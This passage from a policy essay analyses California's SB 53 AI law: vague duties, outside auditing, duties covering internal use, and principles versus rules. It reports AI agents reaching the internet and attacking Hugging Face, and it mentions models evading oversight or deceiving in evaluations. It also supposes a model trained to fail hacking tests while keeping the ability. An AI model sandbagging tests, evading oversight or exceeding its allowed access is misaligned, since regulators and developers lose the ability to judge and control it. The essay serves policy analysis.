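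Low fines for vague duties are a serious problem when the harm could be enormous, because the vague duties may be the ones that matter most. For example, a duty to provide "adequate" protection for a model that can break into banks matters more than a duty to publish a web page. A company that knows it faces only small fines for the first few years might also do very little in that time. Regulators could reduce this problem by ordering corrections from the start and fining companies that ignore the orders, since by then the companies know what the regulator wants.

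### Outside verification

Most of these duties rely on what companies report about themselves. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. In one case a watchdog compared public documents, and in another the victim of an attack raised the alarm. OpenAI could not have reported the Hugging Face attack while it was happening because it did not know about it.

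SB 53 gives the public little information to check. Companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. The state will publish only anonymised and combined information about incidents. Legislators had planned to make the internal assessments public but removed that requirement, according to the California Legislature.

Legislators have gone back and forth on requiring outside testing. According to CSIS, California added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, while New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Both states now ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in a law it approved in 2026. California has since partly reversed course. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*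 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September.

The strongest evidence for outside checks comes from New York City's hiring law, where state auditors found many potential breaches that the responsible agency had missed. An outside tester might similarly have noticed that OpenAI's agents could reach the internet.

Giving outside auditors access to a model creates another way to steal it, and few people are qualified to test the most advanced systems. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, like the tax lawyers whose advice gradually loosened. Auditors also can't fix an unclear duty. They can check whether a company assigned its models to risk tiers, but if the law requires only "adequate" security, each auditor has to invent a standard.

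### Duties that follow internal use

Rules that begin when a company sells a model give it an incentive to keep the model in-house. SB 53 addresses this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including a model evading oversight, and by requiring the developer to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The law does not define "extensively", so a company that runs thousands of agents for a weekend could reasonably doubt whether that counts.

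OpenAI originally opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It wanted companies to watch for conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition is fairly precise and would cover the attack, but it would apparently leave out an agent that took over somebody's computers without reading anything private. Muchmore warns that arguments for legal certainty are often really about who should bear the costs, and a company that proposes a precise definition also proposes what the definition leaves out.

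Rules on internal use could discourage useful safety work. California criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from the models it was testing, but testers sometimes have to remove them to find out what a model can do. A company afraid of liability might run fewer such tests and then release a model without knowing its abilities. SB 53 exempts deception during evaluations designed to provoke it, which protects this kind of research. A better rule might let companies test dangerous abilities but require them to isolate the tests from the internet and monitor them throughout. An inspector could check both requirements, and they would apply whether or not the company plans to sell the model.

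### Principles first and rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, and make them more specific over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones. Detailed rules written now would probably require the wrong things. Under this approach, regulators would also have to supervise closely how companies apply the principles, and urgently hire the experts to do so.

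The evidence on vague rules shows that those last two conditions are essential, because weakly enforced principles encourage quiet non-compliance. California lets companies choose their own methods, as Schuett and colleagues would expect at this stage, but has provided much less of the supervision.

Precise rules have problems of their own, even when regulators know more. Suppose a rule lets a company release a model only if it fails certain hacking tests. The company could train the model to do badly on those tests while keeping its ability to hack. Within a year or two, the tests might be so easy that every model could pass them, and the rule would then ban harmless products. Regulators could keep adding tests and exceptions, but Muchmore argues that past some point, added complexity makes the law less certain.

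Some duties can be written as precise rules now, without more research. For example, a rule could require a company to report a security breach within a fixed number of days or say which models its framework covers. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is much harder, and a numerical limit chosen too early could do more damage than a vague standard. Schuett and colleagues also expect the right degree of detail to differ between requirements.

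Regulators also need experience to turn principles into rules, and frontier AI regulators will have few cases to learn from because so few companies build these models. The Commission's formal requests to AI companies since August could provide some of that experience. Other developers can learn from these requests only if the Commission publishes its conclusions, including when it decides that a company did enough.
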